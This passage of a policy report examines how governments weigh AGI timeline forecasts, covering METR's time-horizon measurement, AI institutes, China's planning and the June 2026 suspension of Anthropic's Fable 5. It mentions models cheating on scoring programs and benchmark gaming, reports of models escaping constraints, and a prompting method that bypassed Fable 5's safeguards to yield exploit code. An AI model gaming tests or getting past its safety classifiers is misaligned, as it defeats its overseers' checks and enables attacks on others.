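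A conditional trigger is a decision a government makes in advance but carries out only if a specified event occurs. Congress could approve money for secure computing and release it only when government testers confirm that a model can do the work of a senior AI researcher. Suppose the computing costs 10 and avoids a loss of 50 if the 2027 forecast is right. Buying it now makes sense only if the forecast has more than a 20% chance of being right, so a government that puts the chance at 14% would wait. If planning the purchase costs 1 and the government pays the other 10 only when the trigger is met, the plan is worthwhile above 2.5%, because the government spends 1 for a chance to save a net 40.

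That calculation assumes the trigger fires only when it should and early enough to help. If it also fires 10% of the time when the forecast is wrong, the expected cost at 14% rises from 1 to about 1.9, still well below the expected saving of 5.6. Delay is a bigger problem, because a trigger that releases money into the ordinary two-year cycle saves nothing.

### If officials had been certain

If the Pentagon's leaders had become certain in December 2026 that AI would replace the best AI researchers in 2027, the 2028 budget request would probably still have gone to the White House almost unchanged, because the services had already built their plans. The budget would therefore have been nearly the same whether the forecast was right or wrong, so it is no reason to doubt the forecast.

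The steering committee's job includes examining the forecasts, so it could respond differently in the two cases. If it judged the 2027 date plausible in its January 2027 report, the Pentagon could move existing money within months and Congress could add more to the unfinished 2028 bill. If officials instead sent the report's recommendations through the normal process, the first new programmes would start in October 2028.

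## Government AI institutes and the shortage of technical staff

The Pentagon's steering committee has to examine forecasts of AGI, but checking them means testing the models behind them, and few people in any government can do that. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have each created an office to supply the expertise. The British office has far more money than the American one. In November 2026 the British office's directors gave the prime minister a warning about the pace of AI that was close to the labs' own. He announced a response the next day, but it included no new fiscal, labour or defence plans.

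### Money, leadership and access

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by late October 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. If the centre had to match a lab's offer of $1 million for each employee, it could afford ten. The British budget of about $80 million would pay for about 320 people at the lower figure or 80 at the higher one.

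The American centre has also struggled to keep a director. One lasted only days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August the centre had stopped publishing its findings on how safely models performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings, while others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more money.

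Some legislators want to make the centre permanent. In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would write it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A lab that was bluffing about its models would have some reason to avoid well-funded government testers, although voluntary testing poses little risk to a company that can withdraw from it.

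A small centre has to rely on outsiders. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). *How to game the METR plot* lists Scale among the possible suppliers of training tasks to AI developers. The centre needs enough staff of its own to check DualChem's quality, though Scale's possible ties to developers don't make it a bad test.

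The UK AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release. The October 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about twice its current annual budget. The institute has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models in cybersecurity. It put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It has also published a study of AI persuasion in *Science*.

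The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than the British and American institutes, which depend on the labs' cooperation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself. But the act exempts research and development before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission's powers are weakest over the unreleased models that matter most for a forecast. Legal access is also of little use without people who can run the tests. The Commission cited mainly company executives to support its own 2025 forecast.

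### What it takes to check a date

To check independently a lab's claim that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, an official first needs a definition of "powerful AI" precise enough that a test could contradict the claim. Testers then need access to the lab's best model, even if it is unreleased, and tasks the lab has not trained it on. They also need to know how long skilled people take to do those tasks, and have enough computing power to give the model a fair attempt. If the model does poorly, engineers have to be able to tell whether the model is weak or the test is broken.

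This evidence shows only what a model can do now. To judge a lab's predicted date, an official also needs comparable measurements from several years and some reason to think the trend will continue. METR's time horizon metric is the best-known attempt to provide them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timing them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable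 timings, METR uses estimates.

METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and adjusts the setup using a small set of practice tasks. The model attempts each real task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve can be written as:

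Probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (human time ÷ time horizon)^steepness]

When the human time equals the time horizon, the fraction in the brackets is one and the probability of success is 50%. The steepness measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a steepness of one, the model would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, would be 30 minutes.

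The model's 50% horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long the model can work alone. The model often finishes a task several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also does not mean the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was just over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

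METR also compares models with contractors who come to each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project would probably finish sooner, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a full day of that employee's work.

### The latest values

In March 2025 METR put the best models' time horizon at about 50 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's result that August, it would have reached 12 hours around the start of 2027. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, about eleven months earlier.

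Progress surprised even people close to the measurements. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had often estimated how long they would take a person instead of measuring it. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

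On 20 November, METR published a harder set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on the abilities needed to speed up AI research and concludes that these are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the earlier doubling time as four months, which fits recent models better than METR's original seven.

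### From a trend to a date

An official can turn the trend into a date by choosing the length of task a model must be able to complete. The dates below are based on the 12-hour estimate for February 2026, a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Task a model must complete half the time | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| A month of human work | May 2027 | April 2028 |
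| A year of human work | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| A year of human work, if the test overstates real ability 33-fold | March 2030 | May 2033 |

The dates span six years, although they all come from the same measurement. Starting from one end of its confidence interval would make them five to eight months later, and starting from the other would make them 10 to 17 months earlier. None of them is a forecast of AGI, because nobody has shown which task length, if any, corresponds to AGI.

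The 33-fold figure comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If ability at real work doubles as quickly as test scores, a 33-fold gap delays a given milestone by 20 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower. Naam argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If the gap is widening, even the bottom row of the table could be too early.

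Naam's comparison is the most serious objection because it concerns the work that short-timeline forecasts depend on. METR's newer results support it. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Labs can train a model intensively on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research question was a good choice. Progress on tasks with quick, clear answers may therefore be a poor guide to when AI can run a research programme.

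Labs may also train on the skills that METR tests. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an earlier version of the measure had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, many of them cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning exercises. A developer could buy similar exercises as training data, and one or two extra successes would lengthen its model's horizon considerably. A lab could do this without meaning to cheat, because customers want the same skills. METR's new tasks reduce the problem, but only until labs start training on similar ones.

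Errors in the human timings matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed attempts and uncertain times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A large systematic error in the timings could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but on a steady trend that would shift the date of reaching a given horizon by only five to eight months. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

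Equal increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so models could progress from two-minute to 30-minute tasks without improving much. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Some of the rapid growth in task length before 2025 may therefore have been easier to achieve than it looked, but the growth since then was not.

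An official who knew all this could defend any date from 2027 to well into the 2030s. Even a range that wide would have changed some decisions. It makes an outright dismissal of Anthropic's forecast hard to justify, and it doesn't support certainty about 2027 either.

### What the labs see first

METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and it doesn't have enough staff to test every release. A lab can use a new model for months before releasing it. If it does so for four months, and horizons double every four months, the lab's best model will have twice the horizon of the best one on sale. A government without special access that could test only open-weight models would be further behind. If open-weight models trail the best ones on sale by four to seven months generally, as they do in cybersecurity, the lab's horizon would be about four to seven times as long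 as that of any model the government could test.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much more access, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised the main finding, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing.

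Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, and it disclosed which important evidence was missing. It also cautioned that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. An official outside the company therefore has to trust METR's judgement on evidence that experts might interpret differently.

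Naam's argument for slower progress also depends on the labs, because OpenAI and Google chose which internal figures to release. The best evidence on both sides of the timeline debate now comes from inside the companies. If AI is progressing twice as fast as before, a government six months behind is missing twice as much progress.

### What the British government did with the warning

The UK shows what can happen when a government has experts and listens to them. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, discussed the labs' growing use of AI to build their next models and wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for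 global action* (2026) quotes their central judgement, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They said they were "highly uncertain" about this, and they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham took the warning seriously. On 30 November he read its central judgement to a parliamentary committee, including the directors' uncertainty, and said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He had the letter published that afternoon. Recent cyberattacks had also contributed to his concern. One had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before, apparently with help from AI, and Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

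*Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the measures that followed. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The government will review every department's cyber defences, pass a bill that requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and publish a national cyber plan on 9 December. Burnham also wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Its principles include human control and independent checks on developers.

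None of these measures prepares the public finances for a fall in income tax revenue, plans for displaced workers or adapts a defence programme to much more capable AI. The official fiscal forecast published a month earlier had included only a small gain from AI. Most of the AI money in the October Budget was for security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted £415 million for four security programmes out of £621 million in itemised spending.

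The omissions are weak evidence that the government discounted the warning. One day is too short to rewrite a fiscal forecast, and the Budget came before the letter. The directors also warned about losing control of AI, not about unemployment, so it was natural for Burnham to respond with safety and security measures. The fiscal forecast and defence plans due in 2027 will be a fairer test of whether the government takes the institute's warning into account, because ministers now know about it.

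The G20 plan's more immediate weakness is that leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings put fully self-improving AI less than a year away, which would be before the leaders could sign the compact. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20's earlier meeting in Miami, but they will not be binding.

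Although Prime Minister Burnham had the best-funded of these institutes, he also had to telephone Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research.

### How experts can mislead a government

An official without expertise can be too quick to accept or dismiss a lab's date. The same organisation has reported a 12-hour time horizon and found that models failed to design a single useful evaluation. An official who sees the first result might think that AI can now do any professional's job for a day and a half and accept the date on that basis, while one who reads the second might dismiss it just as quickly.

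Hiring from the labs helps government institutes, because people who have trained frontier models know where test results are misleading. But many of them joined a lab because they already thought AGI was close, and some may hope to go back. University researchers can have the opposite habit of avoiding bold forecasts. Cotra's experience is a warning against assuming that specialists always exaggerate. A government that hires from both groups and makes them record their forecasts before each test could learn whose judgement to trust.

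Government institutes also rely on AI companies for money and access. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for Britain's new AI biosecurity lab, twice the £100 million the government is investing. The AI Security Institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. These arrangements give officials knowledge they could not buy, but an institute that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to be careful about criticising the company's current model.

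An institute's value depends on whether it would report something different if the labs were wrong. Suppose a good institute would call a short timeline plausible 80% of the time if the timeline were correct and 30% of the time if it were wrong. Its endorsement would raise a government's estimate that the timeline is correct from 10% to about 23%, compared with 14% after a lab's own announcement. If the institute shared the labs' assumptions and endorsed wrong timelines 60% of the time, its endorsement would raise the estimate only to about 13%.

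The American centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders would hear nothing from it regardless of whether the labs' dates were right. British ministers did hear a warning, from an institute that could have told them the opposite. It is still unknown whether the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence would plan differently if the warning proved right.

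## How China's government treats its own labs' predictions

China's government has also planned for AI without giving a year for AGI, but without a public fight over safety advocates like the one in Washington. So planning habits and economic priorities may explain more of the American caution than hostility does. But Chinese lab leaders often talk about AGI and rarely give a date for it, so officials in Beijing have had fewer short-timeline claims to discount.

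### What Chinese lab leaders have said

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that builds the Qwen models, has made some of the boldest claims. In early 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal", according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate about whether China is racing to build AGI. Wu expected AGI to perform more than 80% of human capabilities and to create the world's largest industry, because wages make up about half of world output.

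*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) reports that Wu raised the goal to superintelligence in September 2025 and called AGI a certainty. Wu described three stages: general intelligence, autonomous action, and systems that improve themselves. An eyewitness wrote in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) that no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before.

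The closest the speech came to giving a date was in a plan for energy use. According to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025), Alibaba's cloud division planned for its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. That is growth of about 26% a year, which a company might also plan for if it expected only a booming cloud business.

*The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Wu said in November that AGI was already a reality. Taken literally, that put AGI's arrival ten months before OpenAI's Greg Brockman did. But Wu set a low bar for AGI. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, a summary of the September speech, describes the goal of AGI as freeing people from 80% of routine work, which is much less than matching Nobel Prize winners.

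Other founders have been as ambitious and no more specific. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), spoke of research on superintelligence and of aiming "to lead the world". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, which is more a plan for a decade of work than a forecast of its result. Robin Li of Baidu disagreed with them, saying that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it.

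The founders' caution about dates may come from how they expect AGI to arrive. American labs expect AI that writes code to speed up work on its successor. Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to also need a body. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described the process as a loop in which a model predicts what will happen, acts through a robot, and learns from the result. Robots gather experience in real time, so each cycle takes far longer than it would in software.

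Chinese firms have since moved closer to the American theory. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese firms now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

These leaders also have a stake in what they predict. Zhang, for example, described the loop just before Zhipu went public. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* adds that company statements about AGI often reflect one person's views, because the companies have no shared definition.

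### What the state has planned

The State Council, China's cabinet, adopted its main AI policy on 21 August 2025, twelve days after David Sacks declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, has three deadlines:

- By 2027, the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices should exceed 70%.
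- By 2030, it should exceed 90%, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China should have "fully entered the new intelligent economy and smart society development stage".

The devices include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and watches, so China could come close to the 2030 target without any AI that matches a scientist. The policy never mentions AGI. It supports research on new model designs and urges young researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories", but most of it concerns factories, farms, schools, hospitals and public services. On employment, the State Council wants training in AI skills and support for fields that create jobs, which are measures for gradual change.

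The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026 to guide policy through 2030, promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation. It gives no year for reaching AGI, and its executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

Even that phrase is open to dispute, because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. China's top leaders first used it in spring 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, called for developing the technology. A few months later, a People's Daily article explained the term as AI that can do several tasks, unlike specialised systems, and described it as being in its "early stages". Qian argues that the term is harder to read as general-purpose AI in the 2026 plan, because the plan lists general-purpose large models separately.

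### The warnings of 2026

President Xi Jinping has talked about control more than about timing. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he asked how people can get along with thinking machines (Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026)). Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain under human control at all times and opposed countries stretching the idea of national security to cover AI. *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (陈, 2026), a People's Daily article on the speech, quotes Xi calling for AI to become a "trusted tool" and for risk-warning and emergency-response systems. Neither Xinhua's summary nor the passages in People's Daily contain a date for AGI.

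A week later, the website of Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal, published 钟 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. The commentary did give a date, but it was Elon Musk's prediction that AI might surpass human intelligence by 2030. It also cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, and the sceptical view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. 钟 concluded that loss of control was a real risk and called for faster governance, but ruled out refusing to develop AI.

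In November, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青, 2026), an article in Qiushi itself, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs. But some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the article gives no date and does not call for a slowdown.

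Beijing has its own reasons to publicise such risks. Most of the Qiushi article argues for international rules centred on the United Nations and against export controls on technology. It appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. A government that wanted more say over global AI rules could have published the warning whether or not it expected an intelligence explosion. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning on 27 November, so editors at least did not drop it after the meeting.

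In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, reportedly warned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power and the country's stability (The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026)). Today's chatbots and fake videos could pose that kind of threat, so the warning is little evidence of whether Chen expects AGI.

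### How China specialists read the silence

Many specialists think Beijing mainly wants AI for its economy. The AI Plus targets fit this view, and so does the government's annual work report. DeepSeek's Liang met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, reportedly to discuss the report. The finished version promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones, but ChinaTalk's sceptic found no push for AGI in it. A later manufacturing policy, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls for three to five general-purpose models to be deeply applied in industry.

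This evidence shows what the government pays for more clearly than what it believes, because an adoption policy would contain adoption targets whatever timeline officials expected. The Wire China argued in 2026 that observers had mistaken the focus on deployment for a lack of interest in the frontier, and were then shocked by strong new models from Moonshot and Zhipu. Those models show what the labs can do, but officials may still expect less dramatic results from them.

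Another possibility is that Beijing doubts AGI itself. 杨 (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in a Party journal, described AI as a production tool and not another mind, and warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. But while the essay denies that AI is conscious or has moral responsibility, it sets no limit on AI's abilities, so a tool in this sense could still do most intellectual work. China's research priorities are also evidence against outright disbelief. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes general AI as a key strategic goal of research in both China and the United States.

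A government that believed the labs' predictions could still make the same plans if it were short of chips. 杨 conceded that China still depends on foreign suppliers for high-end training chips, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the Shanghai conference, found that computing power was a real constraint, though labs had partly worked around it. Alibaba's 2025 investment plan came to about $17.5 billion a year. In 2024, Google spent three times that amount and Amazon more than four times. Qian suspects that the shortage affects beliefs as well as spending, since a country with few chips and many factories has reason to prefer a theory in which robots matter most.

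ChinaTalk's sceptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across small and often underused sites. In the sceptic's view, a lack of belief held China back more than a lack of chips. This holds only if the chips were good enough to train frontier models together and their owners would have given them up.

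Johnson argues that China's government takes AGI seriously and has turned it from an implicit aim into an explicit policy goal. The Beijing city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". National planners used almost the same words three years later. Anhui and Shanghai started their own programmes. In April 2025 the scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo. He has described AGI as machines that perceive and adapt to the physical and social world.

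The AI Plus policy doesn't use the term AGI. Johnson overreaches in treating it as proof that AGI had become a national benchmark, because he counts agents, large models and automated science as steps towards AGI. By that method, almost any ambitious AI policy would count as proof, including the American one. At least one national programme was also modest. When the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects after the Politburo's 2023 statement, it grouped them with the metaverse and asked for data centres of just 1,024 chips.

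Silence still doesn't show a lack of interest, because Chinese organisations can pursue an aim without announcing it. In February 2026 the AI company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian considers both to be attempts at recursive self-improvement, although neither organisation used the term.

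Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" fits the public record best. It accounts for both the undated promise in the Five-Year Plan and the adoption targets. It could be wrong about leaders' private views, about which outsiders have almost no evidence.

### What the comparison with Washington supports

The White House and the State Council published their AI plans within five weeks of each other in summer 2025. Both plans omitted AGI and treated wider use of AI as a route to growth. China's official media nonetheless treat safety warnings with respect. In February 2026, *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026) presented excerpts for China Daily from an interview in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences explained why safety should come first. A government can evidently plan without a date for AGI even when it is not in conflict with its own safety advocates.

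The fight may still have made a difference in Washington. A White House on better terms with those advocates might have published an equally undated plan with more preparation in it. Beijing has also shown hostility, dismissing Silicon Valley's warnings of human extinction as "fearmongering" in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chinese censorship could also hide a domestic argument that Americans would have in public.

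The firms' dependence on the state further complicates the comparison. Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for permission to release it to the general public. State-led funds have invested in Zhipu. A premier once favoured Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, but the government later targeted the company in its crackdown on technology firms. Executives at such firms have good reason to describe research in whatever terms officials already use. Qian found state-backed labs doing this by interpreting AI Plus creatively to justify work on AGI. Officials may hear few short timelines because firms have learned not to offer them.

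China also has fewer advanced chips, and the prevailing view there is that AGI will arrive more slowly. Any of these differences could make a government cautious, whatever its planning habits. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that a government can plan as if AGI had no date without being hostile to safety advocates. It can't show how much such hostility contributed to American caution.

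### If AGI had been close

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that China's leaders privately expect AGI by 2030. If they do expect it, they might still leave the date out of the Five-Year Plan 90% of the time, to avoid alarming the public or alerting the United States. If they don't, they would leave it out perhaps 98% of the time. The missing date should lower the observer's estimate only slightly, to about 19%.

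Seeing no effort to gather chips into a few very large clusters would be more informative. If we would see no such effort 50% of the time when leaders expected AGI and 95% of the time when they didn't, seeing none would lower the estimate to about 12%. If the state could usually hide the effort, so that the first figure was 80%, the estimate would fall only to about 17%. ChinaTalk found no sign of such an effort in early 2025.

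Restrictions on the release of Chinese models would be another sign that Beijing expects AGI within a few years, because it would then have reason to stop labs from giving their best models away. By summer 2026, public reports suggested that Beijing was considering export limits on advanced models, but lab leaders told Asia Society they had felt no pressure to stop releasing their models openly.

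The AI Plus targets would look the same in either case. They measure how many people and firms use agents and smart devices in 2027, not whether an agent can do a scientist's job. The State Council also ordered systems for assessing models, monitoring the technology and warning of risks. If those systems test the strongest models and the leadership sees the results, Beijing could reach a different conclusion when AGI is close.

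## The US government's June 2026 block on Anthropic's newest models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. Officials had learned that users could get past some of the safeguards on Fable's hacking abilities, and the administration took about a day to force a frontier model off the market. The same administration's White House advisers had dismissed talk of imminent AGI in August 2025, but officials didn't need a view on when AGI would arrive to act on the safeguard problem.

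### The official reaction to Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Its internal tests had shown that the model could find hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing security tool or human effort, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 US technology and financial firms, and later to about 40 more software companies, so they could fix the flaws in their systems before attackers found them.

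On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

The administration then issued an executive order on 2 June that told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. A week later, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was available to anyone. Those safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. US officials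 and the UK AI Security Institute had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to Anthropic said that the US government did not object.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, reported the problem. Its researchers had found a prompting method that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

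*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

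Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) describes what followed. Officials consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". On the morning of 12 June, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others met to discuss a response. In three calls that day, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official said the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A person close to the company said officials gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and did not provide details of the threat.

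Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off every user, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

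Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, from export regulations, lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

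Neither power fitted the case well. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Fable's users see only its answers, not the trained model. Officials could reply that a foreign lab might copy some of the model's abilities by collecting enough answers, but the regulations already let companies share compiled software with foreign nationals in the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

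Three days later, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised government testers computing power for their research and earlier access to its strongest models.

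### Why a demonstration moved officials

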